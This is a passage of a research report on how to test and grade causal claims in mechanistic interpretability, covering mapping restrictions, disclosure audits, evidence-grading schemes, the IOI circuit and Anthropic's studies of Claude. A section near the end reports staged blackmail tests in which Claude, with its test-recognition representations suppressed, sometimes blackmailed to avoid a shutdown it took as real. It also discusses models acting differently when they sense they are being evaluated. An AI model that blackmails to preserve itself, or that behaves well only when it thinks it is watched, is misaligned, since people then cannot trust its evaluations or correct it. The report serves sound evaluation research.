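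### Restricting the mapping

The usual reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear mappings. A linear mapping usually can't calculate the answer by itself, and in the Pythia experiment linear mappings gave high scores only once the model had learned the task.

But restricting the search to linear mappings is an assumption about the internals. If a model stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search will miss it, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that report such variables. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since Méloux and colleagues' 159 placements didn't rely on learned directions.

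Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings to researchers who have reason to believe the features they want are linear. Everyone else has to trade accuracy against the complexity of the mapping, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. Their results inclined them to favour the linear hypothesis, but they say they can't justify this formally.

The comparison with random weights described earlier can test a mapping without assuming linearity. The eight-layer mapping fails because it scores as well on random weights as on trained ones. The linear mapping passes, which shows that training the model contributed to the score, but not that the encoding is linear.

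Researchers could also choose the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt this would settle much, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should reject a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more neuron.

### Predicting new interventions

A second reply is to require predictions about cases that played no part in finding the explanation. Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence for this requirement. The non-linear mapping's interchange accuracy was very high on new sentences with familiar names, but low on sentences with names absent from training. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the order. Held-out data therefore helps only if it differs from the training data in a way that matters.

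The new cases must also be ones where the rival accounts predict different results. The interventions in the group-operations dispute gave the same kind of result whether or not the set account was true, so they could not have been strong evidence for it. In the toy XOR network, copying n1 from the run on 0 and 0 was informative because the two researchers predicted different outputs.

A standard could build on this by requiring each explanation to predict the result of interventions on the states named by its rivals. In Méloux and colleagues' second search, a placement had to predict only what happens when an experimenter swaps its own neurons. If one explanation puts OR in the first layer and another puts a different value in the second, the first should also predict what happens when someone swaps the second layer's neurons. Méloux and colleagues similarly ask for explanations that either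 account for every state of the network or show that the states they leave out have no effect. Requiring predictions about rivals' states favours no particular unit and would probably eliminate many of the 159 placements, though the study's counts don't show how many.

Some rival explanations of a network may predict the same result for every intervention. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two explanations are equivalent in this way, no experiment on the network will support one over the other, and a neutral standard should accept both.

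### Claiming less, and practical success

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by claiming only an effect. The truth of "Setting this state to zero lowers the logit difference by 3 on these prompts" doesn't depend on which explanation of the network is right. Méloux and colleagues' explanations must all be consistent with the same measured effects, because they describe the same network. But an effect doesn't show what information the state carries, and it gives little reason to expect the same result on very different prompts.

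A more ambitious reply is to judge explanations by what people can do with them. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success would help with an ultimate goal. Researchers then judge progress by the model's behaviour on those tasks, not by internal scores such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. Méloux and colleagues also consider this option, and note that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model's behaviour.

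Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to probes built on autoencoder features, which failed when the inputs came from a different distribution. They consider this a predictable failure of identification, because the training data had not determined which features would carry over.

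They are right that a proxy needs this connection to the goal, but the connection doesn't require anyone to identify the mechanism. Doctors can reasonably expect a drug to work in new patients after trials in many different populations, even if nobody knows how it works. In terms of equivalence classes, a steering method is safe to use if every explanation that fits the tests also predicts that it will work in deployment, even if the explanations disagree about everything else.

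The pragmatic reply is weakest where nobody can test conditions close to the real ones. A monitor for deception might work on every staged example because it detects deception, or because it detects something else those examples share. More success on staged examples won't show which, but an explanation of what the monitor responds to might. Identification results don't remove the uncertainty, because they depend on assumptions, such as that sentiment and topic vary separately in the data, but they show researchers which assumption to check.

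### Harding's criteria for representation

Most of the disputed claims are that a state represents some property. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for such claims in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property, so that the model behaves as if the property were present when it is absent. The first two criteria correspond to the earlier distinction between readable and used information.

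The criteria apply to a neuron, a direction or a group of heads, so they are neutral about units. They also exclude some false candidates. In the toy network from the start of this report, h2 always matched the output but had no effect on it, so it fails the second criterion.

These standards are not neutral about how complicated an encoding may be. With an unrestricted non-linear mapping, researchers could find information about almost any property in a layer, and edit the layer so that the model behaves as if the property had changed. Almost every layer would then count as representing almost every property. To avoid this, researchers have to limit how complex the mapping can be, which brings back the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe.

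The third criterion also leaves room for disagreement about what a state represents. When Wang and colleagues added a second mention of Mary to their sentences, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name much more often. If the heads that detect repetition represent who is giving the drink, they misrepresented Mary as the giver. If they represent which names occur twice, they were correct, and the later heads used the information badly. The experimental result fits both descriptions. Sentences that separate repetition from giving favour the second, but someone had to think of both properties to build those sentences.

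### Where neutrality is possible

Whether a standard can stay neutral therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | Can the test be neutral? | What the researcher has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read refusal from layer 12 | Yes | Nothing, since the claim names the kind of probe |
| Setting this state to zero changes the output by a stated amount on these prompts | Yes | Nothing, since the claim names the state and its replacement |
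| This state carries the sum of the first two numbers | About units, but not about encoding | How complex the mapping may be, and which other variables the state might carry |
| These features are the model's own concepts | No | What makes one set of units the right one |
| The network computes the answer only in this way | No | Which rival explanations are possible |

Researchers can make the last two claims testable by limiting them to a list of candidates. Méloux and colleagues, for example, could have claimed that one of their two candidate algorithms was the only one to pass every swap, and their search would have refuted it. In a language model, nobody can check every group of states that might contain a rival algorithm, so even a claim about two named algorithms has to be limited to the groups that someone checked.

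## What should a study disclose, and how should its evidence be graded?

Some claims hold only for certain inputs, mappings or rival explanations. Readers can judge such a claim if the study states those limits, but two audits of published papers suggest that many studies don't. Researchers have since proposed rules for what a paper should disclose, how to test a claim and how to grade the evidence for it.

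### How papers report their claims now

In their pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues placed each claim on Pearl's ladder (association, intervention, counterfactual) twice, once for the method and once for the wording. Probing counted as association and patching as intervention. For the wording, "predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention and "encodes" as counterfactual. A paper that trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" plurality therefore made a claim two levels stronger than its method supported.

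Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5 per cent) were worded above the level of their method, 76 by one level and 23 by two. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 44 to 63 per cent. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the result. The rate varied more by type of paper, from an average of 64 per cent for circuit discovery to 35 per cent for applied work.

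The figure depends on how one reads a few common phrases. It fell to 47.0 per cent when Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims whose only fault was a phrase such as "the circuit" or a conventional verb. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial annotations interactively, and when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9 per cent. Seven language models classified every claim, and all seven agreed on the level of the wording for only 34 per cent. Their overall agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the minimum of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The audit doesn't show whether any of the findings are wrong, because it compares the wording of claims with the methods used to support them.

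Joshi and colleagues offer authors a checklist of seven items. Here is how someone might fill it in for the IOI circuit:

| Item | Possible entry for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of the logit difference that remains when averages replace all other heads |
| Level of the evidence | Intervention |
| Level the claim needs | Intervention, if the claim is that these 26 heads preserve most of the preference |
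| Does the evidence reach that level? | Yes, but not for the claim that this is the only circuit |
| Alternatives not ruled out | A simpler circuit without the backup heads, which scores almost as well |
| What the researchers varied to test robustness | Names and their order, but not the kind of ablation |
| Scope | GPT-2 Small, on generated sentences with two names |

The checklist is short enough for people to use, but it contradicts the audit. It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim, so the paper about plurality would pass. It also classes interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, whereas the audit classed them as interventional. Authors can avoid the problem by describing the measurement ("a linear probe on layer 8 predicts whether the noun is plural") instead of using a verb like "encodes", which readers may interpret differently.

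Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions that connect their evidence to a causal claim. They chose ten papers to cover circuits, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separately arguing that it was, and three others did so with caveats. Only two clearly separated the score from the argument, and both were critiques of other methods.

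Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is. At least one code also seems too harsh. Lin and Liu record no test in the IOI paper that could have refuted its assumptions, but Wang and colleagues ran one when they looked for signs that their circuit was incomplete, and the circuit did badly.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions. This result was almost guaranteed, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, while a section on assumptions would be in the main text. The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of a causal argument, depending on how they settled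 the disagreements.

They argue that the disagreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions in a form that readers can easily find. They may be right, but the disagreement also suggests that reviewers would apply a disclosure rule inconsistently unless its wording were clearer than the audit's.

### Stating assumptions, as economists do

Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates effects from data. Suppose people who took a training course earn 10 per cent more than people who didn't. The course may have raised their pay, or the people who signed up may have been more ambitious already. An economist who credits the course has to give an identification strategy, which is an explanation of why the two groups are otherwise comparable. For example, a lottery may have decided who got a place. Economists still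 argue about whether such strategies work, but when a study states its strategy, sceptics can see which assumption to challenge.

For interpretability papers that make causal claims, Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
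4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

In their summary of the proposal, they ask for a test of only one core assumption, which would be much less work than the fourth requirement. For four techniques, they also supply templates that authors can copy into a paper and fill in. The table lists some of the assumptions they want authors to state.

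| Technique | Evidence that papers usually report | Assumptions that this evidence leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The patch activates no dormant pathway, and the chosen components include every route to the output |
| Steering with autoencoder features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own units and do not split into simpler ones |
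| Distributed alignment search | Interchange accuracy | The search found an alignment in the model instead of creating one |
| Probing with ablation | Loss of behaviour | The information sits in a small part of the activations, and the ablation removes all of it |

The comparison with econometrics holds only in part. Economists need identification assumptions largely because they can't rerun history with a different policy, but interpretability researchers can rerun the network. Researchers who call a head *the* mechanism need to assume that it is the only route, but they don't need that assumption to report the measured effect of restoring the head.

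Templates for each technique therefore fit slightly awkwardly, because the assumptions a study must defend depend on its claim. A researcher who steers with an autoencoder feature and claims only that refusals increase shouldn't have to defend the assumption that the feature is one of the model's own units. The list for patching also omits the replacement value, although Miller and colleagues changed the IOI circuit's score substantially by varying that value.

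Lin and Liu use the IOI paper as their worked example. Their norm would have required it to state the assumptions that the circuit includes every route to the answer, that patching activates no parallel circuit, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' own search for missing heads counts against the first assumption. The paper would have had to report that failure next to the assumption and explain what it means for the claim.

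### Choices made during the analysis

A paper can list all its assumptions without showing how many other analyses would have been equally reasonable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran circuit discovery under 7,561 combinations of defensible analytic choices and obtained 3,218 different circuits. The median pair of circuits had only 4 per cent of their connections in common, and 1 per cent of pairs overlapped by more than 80 per cent.

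The average overlap was about 14 per cent, roughly 45 times what chance would produce, so the circuits were far from arbitrary. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in size. If a circuit with 20 connections lies entirely inside one with 500, their overlap is only 20/500, or 4 per cent. Even so, readers shown one circuit need to know which choices produced it and which alternatives the researchers tried.

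Pre-registration, in which researchers record their predictions and decision rules before they see the results, guards against picking the most attractive analysis afterwards. *Explanation Multiplicity* pre-registered its thresholds. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes making pre-registration a standard step. Researchers would derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before they generate the test data, and test it on models they have not examined. They would then intervene at several strengths with suitable controls, and finally test whether the claim holds on different kinds of data.

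Testing on other models is appropriate for a claim about how language models in general perform a task. If the claim is about only one model, researchers need a different blind test, such as a prediction about a new kind of prompt.

### Five dimensions without an overall grade

Barez and colleagues focus more on which experiments to run than on how to word a claim. Their protocol has five steps. Researchers first define the model, layers, behaviour and clear criteria for success. They then choose baselines, such as random directions or single neurons. Next, they apply their method with several random seeds and settings. Finally, they evaluate the result on five dimensions and report the results for all five, including unfavourable ones.

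| Dimension | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a component's estimated importance matches the effect of intervening on it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour, or of the activations, the explanation covers |
| Stability | Whether the result survives new seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity, plus interchange interventions |
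| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or repair the model's behaviour better with the explanation |

Barez and colleagues prioritize different checks for different techniques. For autoencoders, they ask whether training with a different random seed gives similar features. For steering, they ask for tests at several strengths and a search for side effects. For probes, they ask for interventions on the probe's direction, which many probing studies never attempt.

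Unlike the other measures, human interpretability does not test whether a state causes an output. Suppose people predict a model's answers correctly 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 75 per cent with it. The gain of 15 percentage points shows that the explanation is useful. But a state can cause an output even if nobody understands the description of it, so a small gain is no reason to doubt the causal result.

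One of the stability measures also rewards researchers for testing fewer settings. It divides the gap between the best and worst results across settings by the average result, and a lower score is better. A researcher who tries two settings and gets 0.80 and 0.84 scores 0.04/0.82, or about 0.05. A more thorough researcher who tries 50 settings might get results from 0.60 to 0.90 with an average of 0.80, for a score of 0.375. The gap can never shrink as a researcher tries more settings, so the measure makes careful work look unstable. Requiring everyone to test the same list of settings would be fairer.

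Barez and colleagues don't combine the dimensions into a grade. They therefore don't have to decide how to weigh stability against sufficiency, for example, but they leave that decision to readers, who may not be able to make it.

### Grades of evidence

Mechanistic Validity, a website on evaluating claims about circuits, does offer grades. Its main pages list no authors, and its taxonomy was last updated on 16 May 2026. It sorts evidence into five types of validity. Construct validity concerns whether the thing the researchers named is a coherent concept, and measurement validity concerns whether the instruments are reliable. Internal validity concerns cause and effect, external validity concerns whether the findings hold under other conditions, and interpretive validity concerns whether the interpretation goes beyond the evidence.

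Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page defines five tiers. A claim moves up only if it meets every condition of the next tier.

| Tier | Main evidence required | Example on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that a test could refute, and one measurement | A probe's accuracy |
| Causally suggestive | Necessity, compared with random components | The IOI circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, specificity and consistent, reliable measurements | A circuit that compares numbers |
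| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, and success on new prompts or model sizes | Heads that continue repeated sequences |
| Validated within scope | A known function for every component, a confirmed new prediction and tested limits | A toy network that does modular addition |

Two further verdicts are outside the sequence. A claim is "underdetermined" if rival claims fit the evidence equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it.

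The tiers are based largely on GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as inconsistent results, imprecise estimates or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

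In GRADE, a problem usually lowers the rating by a level or two, while on the Mechanistic Validity website the weakest type of evidence limits the whole grade. A study with excellent interventions but unreliable measurements stays at "Proposed". The advantage of this rule is that researchers can't make up for a missing test by repeating the tests they have already passed. But two claims can get the same grade for different reasons, so the site asks that each verdict include the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope.

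The order of the tiers can give mechanisms with backups too low a grade. In the OR gate on the input (1, 1), each state has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0. Since the second tier requires necessity, neither state can rise above "Proposed" on that input, even though an experimenter has shown by intervention that each is enough to produce the output.

The site's grades are also inconsistent. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks "Triangulated" below "Mechanistically supported" and says that no published paper has reached "Validated", while the page on verdicts reverses the order and gives a published example of the top tier. A researcher who describes a circuit as "Triangulated" would therefore need to specify which page's definition applies. Because the project has anonymous authors, no apparent peer review and two definitions of the same grades, it is more useful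 as a list of missing tests than as an authority.

### The IOI circuit under two schemes

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* grades the IOI circuit as "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". Barez and colleagues have not published an assessment of the circuit, but one can apply their dimensions to the results that Wang, Miller and their colleagues reported.

| Question | Mechanistic Validity | Barez and colleagues' dimensions |
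|---|---|---|
| Are the 26 heads sufficient? | Pass, but only for some kinds of ablation | 0.87 when averages replace the other heads |
| Are they necessary? | Pass, but only for some kinds of ablation | 0.05 for the name movers alone, because the backup heads take over |
| Are they specific to this task? | Not tested | No score |
| Is the result stable? | Partly: it holds for different names and both orders | The score changes with the kind of ablation |
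| Is the explanation good? | Strong, because the story is coherent | No score without a study of human readers |
| Overall | Second of five tiers | No overall grade |

By either scheme's standard, nobody has shown the circuit to be specific. An experimenter could test its specificity by ablating the 26 heads and measuring the effect on control tasks, such as matching verbs to their subjects.

They disagree most about necessity, and the case study's passing grade there is hard to defend. It reports that ablating one name mover lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, but removing all of them lowers it by only 5 per cent, or about 0.18. The 1.2 figure may be the head's direct contribution before the backup heads respond. The case study also describes 87 per cent as the drop from ablating the circuit, but it is the share that remains after ablating everything else.

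A claim stays in the lowest tier unless there is evidence of necessity, so a claim about the name movers alone might belong there. A claim about all 26 heads, which include the backups, would probably meet the requirement, but the 87 per cent figure doesn't establish that.

The schemes also treat the explanation differently. The case study gives it a strong mark because each step follows logically from the last and fits the order of the layers. Barez and colleagues would want evidence that it helps people predict what GPT-2 does. Coherence is a weak test, since a false explanation can be coherent too. Wang and colleagues' successful prediction about a second mention of Mary is better evidence. The case study omits that result, and it doesn't clearly fit any of Barez and colleagues' dimensions unless someone tests whether other readers of the explanation would make the same prediction.

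Finally, the case study seems to break two of the site's rules. A claim isn't supposed to sit between tiers, so "approaching" the third tier should have no effect on the verdict. Unreliable measurement is also supposed to hold a claim at "Proposed", but the case study places the circuit a tier higher without reporting a confidence interval for the 87 per cent. This is an error only if a missing interval counts as a failure, which is unclear from the rules.

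Much of the difficulty comes from giving one grade to "the IOI circuit". There is good support for the claim that these 26 heads preserve most of the preference on these sentences when averages replace the other heads' outputs, but very little for the claim that they are GPT-2's only mechanism for the task. Grading the two claims separately would be more informative than giving an average or a minimum over both.

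### Review that continues after publication

Much of the evidence in this example appeared after Wang and colleagues' paper, so any grade fixed at publication would now be out of date. Lan and colleagues want review to continue indefinitely. They propose a public platform where people post replications, failed replications, criticisms and follow-up results too small for their own paper. The community would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record the experiments, assumptions and other claims that each claim depends on.

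The tracking system may be the most useful part. If ten later papers relied on the IOI circuit's 87 per cent score, the system could flag all ten at once when a new result about ablation affected that score. Such results are now easy to miss. Miller and colleagues also described theirs in a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which someone who reads only the original paper won't see. Lan and colleagues point out that similar discussions are scattered across chat servers and social media, and that some will eventually disappear.

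Continuous review might have shown sooner how the two accounts of group operations fit together, but someone would still have had to do the mathematics. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would also depend on volunteers. Volunteers would probably give famous circuits plenty of scrutiny but might never check a little-read paper that a company relied on.

MIAME, a biological standard from 2001, and GRADE have both been cited as precedents for interpretability guidelines. MIAME sets out the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. It doesn't cover the strength of the evidence, which GRADE is used to rate. An interpretability equivalent of MIAME would require researchers to report the prompts, code, replacement values, metric and number of candidates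 searched, and a study with very weak evidence could meet it in full. The field could adopt a minimum reporting standard long before it agreed on how to grade evidence.

### Thresholds, cost and box-ticking

Any grade needs a cutoff, and nobody has a good basis for choosing one. A sufficiency score of 0.87 would pass at a threshold of 0.80 but fail at 0.90. Mechanistic Validity lets researchers state their own tolerance, which makes the choice visible, but a researcher who already knows the score can choose a tolerance that it meets. Barez and colleagues accept that thresholds may lack any theoretical basis and will need calibration. Networks with planted circuits could help by showing which scores correct and incorrect explanations tend to get. Until thresholds are calibrated, reporting the score with its confidence interval and random baseline is safer than reporting a pass.

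Some requirements take more money and time to meet than others. Reporting the replacement value or the number of heads searched takes almost no effort. Checking a paper's wording with language models is cheap but unreliable. Joshi and colleagues estimate that their eight models classified the claims for about $139 in total. Repeating an analysis across seeds, settings and paraphrases can multiply the computing bill, and Barez and colleagues warn that evaluating all five dimensions may be prohibitively expensive for large studies. Human studies also require recruiting participants and take more time.

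Automation may reduce part of the effort. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that its developers tested on 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents. It checks whether the claims match the evidence, whether the results reproduce when an agent reruns the work, and whether they generalise. Such a system could confirm that the code for the IOI circuit gives 87 per cent. Establishing that averages were a sensible replacement would require a further experiment and some judgement about the claim.

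Lin and Liu worry that authors would paste in standard assumptions unthinkingly, and they ask reviewers to look for real tests instead of completed sections. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Both risks are greatest when authors assess themselves in general terms. They can write "We tested robustness" about almost any study, but a form that requires the score when internal states are replaced with zeros, averages and resampled values makes bluffing much harder, because an empty cell is obvious.

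A standard can also become fixed before researchers know which tests are good. If the field had required mean ablation in 2022, the original IOI study would have met the requirement, and later researchers might have had less reason to try other replacement values. Lan and colleagues therefore want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and say that nobody should trust an auditing system until it has been tried out. This is a good argument against compulsory thresholds and a preferred technique, but a much weaker one against disclosure, since a list of replacement values and rejected analyses would still be useful if the preferred test changed.

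### Who has adopted a standard?

No journal, standards body, regulator or AI laboratory appears to require any of these schemes. Lan and colleagues write that the field still has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to auditing. The schemes come from position papers, a survey, a conference paper and an anonymous website, and none reports a trial in which reviewers used its rules to accept or reject papers.

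Lin and Liu suggest adding their requirements to the submission checklists that machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS already use, which is the easiest route to adoption. A conference could test this on a random half of its interpretability submissions and have independent readers judge whether the claims in those papers matched their evidence more closely than the claims in the other half did.

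## How well do causal claims about frontier models meet these tests?

Anyone can download GPT-2 Small and repeat the IOI experiments with a different replacement value, but outsiders can't do this with Claude because its developer, Anthropic, keeps the weights private. Anthropic has published causal claims about Claude's internal states. Its researchers report that Claude behaves better partly because it recognises tests, that it can sometimes name a concept they have put into its activations, and that a small set of states carries much of its unspoken reasoning.

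### Recognising a test

To check whether a model would blackmail someone, developers stage a situation in which it could. If the model declines because it recognises that the situation is staged ("evaluation awareness"), the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic investigated whether the model's internal representations related to being tested affect its behavior, and published the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). According to a news report, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active when Claude read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these representations by steering, Claude mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved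 more often. Tim Hua, an outside researcher, adds that they used both autoencoder features and directions derived from pairs of statements, such as one that a scenario was real and another that it was fictional. Using both sources makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one autoencoder's features.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report a later experiment on the same model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used directions that each correspond to a word the model might say, and removed those for words about staged or artificial situations. They then ran six versions of a blackmail scenario 30 times each. Claude stated that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, or 7 per cent. In the large majority of runs, Claude still declined on ethical grounds.

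Barez and colleagues' formula gives these directions a necessity of 1 − 3/71 = 0.96 for saying that the scenario is a test, but only 1 − 167/180 = 0.07 for declining to blackmail. The 0.96 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the directions are defined by the words they lead the model to say. Removing them might stop Claude from saying "fictional" even if it still recognised the fiction. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues left out words the model was about to output, to avoid this confusion.

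The blackmail attempts are better evidence because they don't depend on Claude's use of those words. If the ablation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they came from only six prompts, so we can't use it to estimate how often the effect would appear in other scenarios.

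Claude may have resorted to blackmail more often because it no longer recognised the test, or because removing so many directions impaired its judgement more generally. In the examples that Gurnee and colleagues quote, Claude treats its impending shutdown as real, which favours the first explanation. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would be a stronger check.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Evaluations also seem largely distinguishable from real use in the model's internal representations, but evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. These effects indicate how much the model uses the information that can be read from its representations. A modest average effect can still matter for rare, harmful actions. A rise in blackmail attempts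 from zero to 7 per cent barely changes the necessity score, but it would be a serious finding about a deployed model.

### Reporting an injected concept

When a chatbot says that it is thinking about the sea, it may be describing an internal state or just producing the kind of answer that people give. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking about it:

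1. Record the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the "bread" vector to the activations while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports a thought before it has mentioned bread, and then identifies it correctly.

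The timing requirement in step 4 means the model can't infer the injection from its own repeated mentions of bread.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, but that is far too low to explain the successes. Lindsey tried many layers and several strengths, so selection probably inflates the 20 per cent figure a little. But the same layer also worked best in a separate experiment, in which the model had to copy a sentence and name the concept injected while it read that sentence. Its success there also shows that injection doesn't simply make the model misread the text.

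Lindsey ruled out some simpler explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors make the model answer "yes" | Inject them during unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no" | No increase in "yes" |
| The model claims a detection so that it can talk about the concept | Let it talk about any concept if it detects nothing | It still detected 18% of 50 injections |
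| Any disturbance has the same effect | Inject random vectors | Detection in 9 of 100 trials, and only at a much greater strength |

The random vectors are a stricter baseline than no injection, and they show that the model can detect a vector that doesn't represent a known concept. Lindsey also injected the negatives of the concept vectors. The model detected these about as well as the originals, but the words it reported detecting followed no clear pattern. Detecting an injected vector and identifying its content therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

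Replications in 2026 support this distinction. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, when Lindsey tested a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, its false alarms most often named "apple" and "elephant". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection and no false alarms across many prompts, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey co-wrote that paper, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

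An accurate report of the concept is also weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. Steering a model towards "bread" makes it talk about bread whether or not it can introspect, so once it has said that it detects a thought, the steering may be what makes it name bread. Lindsey accepts this and regards the detection as the surprising part.

The detection claim doesn't need a natural intervention, because it concerns whether the model can detect something abnormal. But a model might detect injections without being able to report its ordinary states. Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter such injections in training. He also used only a few prompt templates, and says that the vectors may represent more than the intended word.

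In another of his experiments, which is closer to ordinary use, he forced Claude to answer with an irrelevant word, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if he had injected the word's vector before the forced answer, but injecting it afterward didn't have a similar effect. Whether Claude says it meant the word therefore depends on its earlier activations as well as on whether the word fits the text. This effect was strongest at a different layer from detection, so "introspection" here probably covers several mechanisms.

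### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues make the broader claim that Claude can report, control and reason with only a small set of its internal states, and that much more of its processing is outside this set. They compare the set to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

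They identify these states with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation near the output at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′. The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that point or later.

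The J-space is the set of all activations formed by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. Since the J-lens isn't trained on the tasks used to test it, it can't learn a task's answers the way a flexible mapping can.

The main intervention swaps the amounts of two concepts. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must first work out that the animal is a spider. If the activations contain 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything else alone. Claude's answer then changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Because each success in this interchange test requires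 a specific new answer, general damage to the model can't easily explain the result.

Swapping the "spider" direction might change the answer directly, because that direction may already contain some "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that Claude represents the animal before it works out the number.

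It is also possible that any representation of a spider would work equally well. To test this, the researchers obtained concept vectors without the J-lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped the parts separately. They did this for the two-step questions and for a simpler task in which Claude thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it.

| What they swapped | Naming an item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: target is the top output |
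|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the separate vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space values held at normal | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the typical vector's variance in the naming task and 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step questions, but it produced most of the effect. In the naming task, this partly follows from the method, because the J-lens picks directions for their effect on what the model says. The two-step result is more informative, because the "spider" direction was chosen for its effect on saying "spider", not "8".

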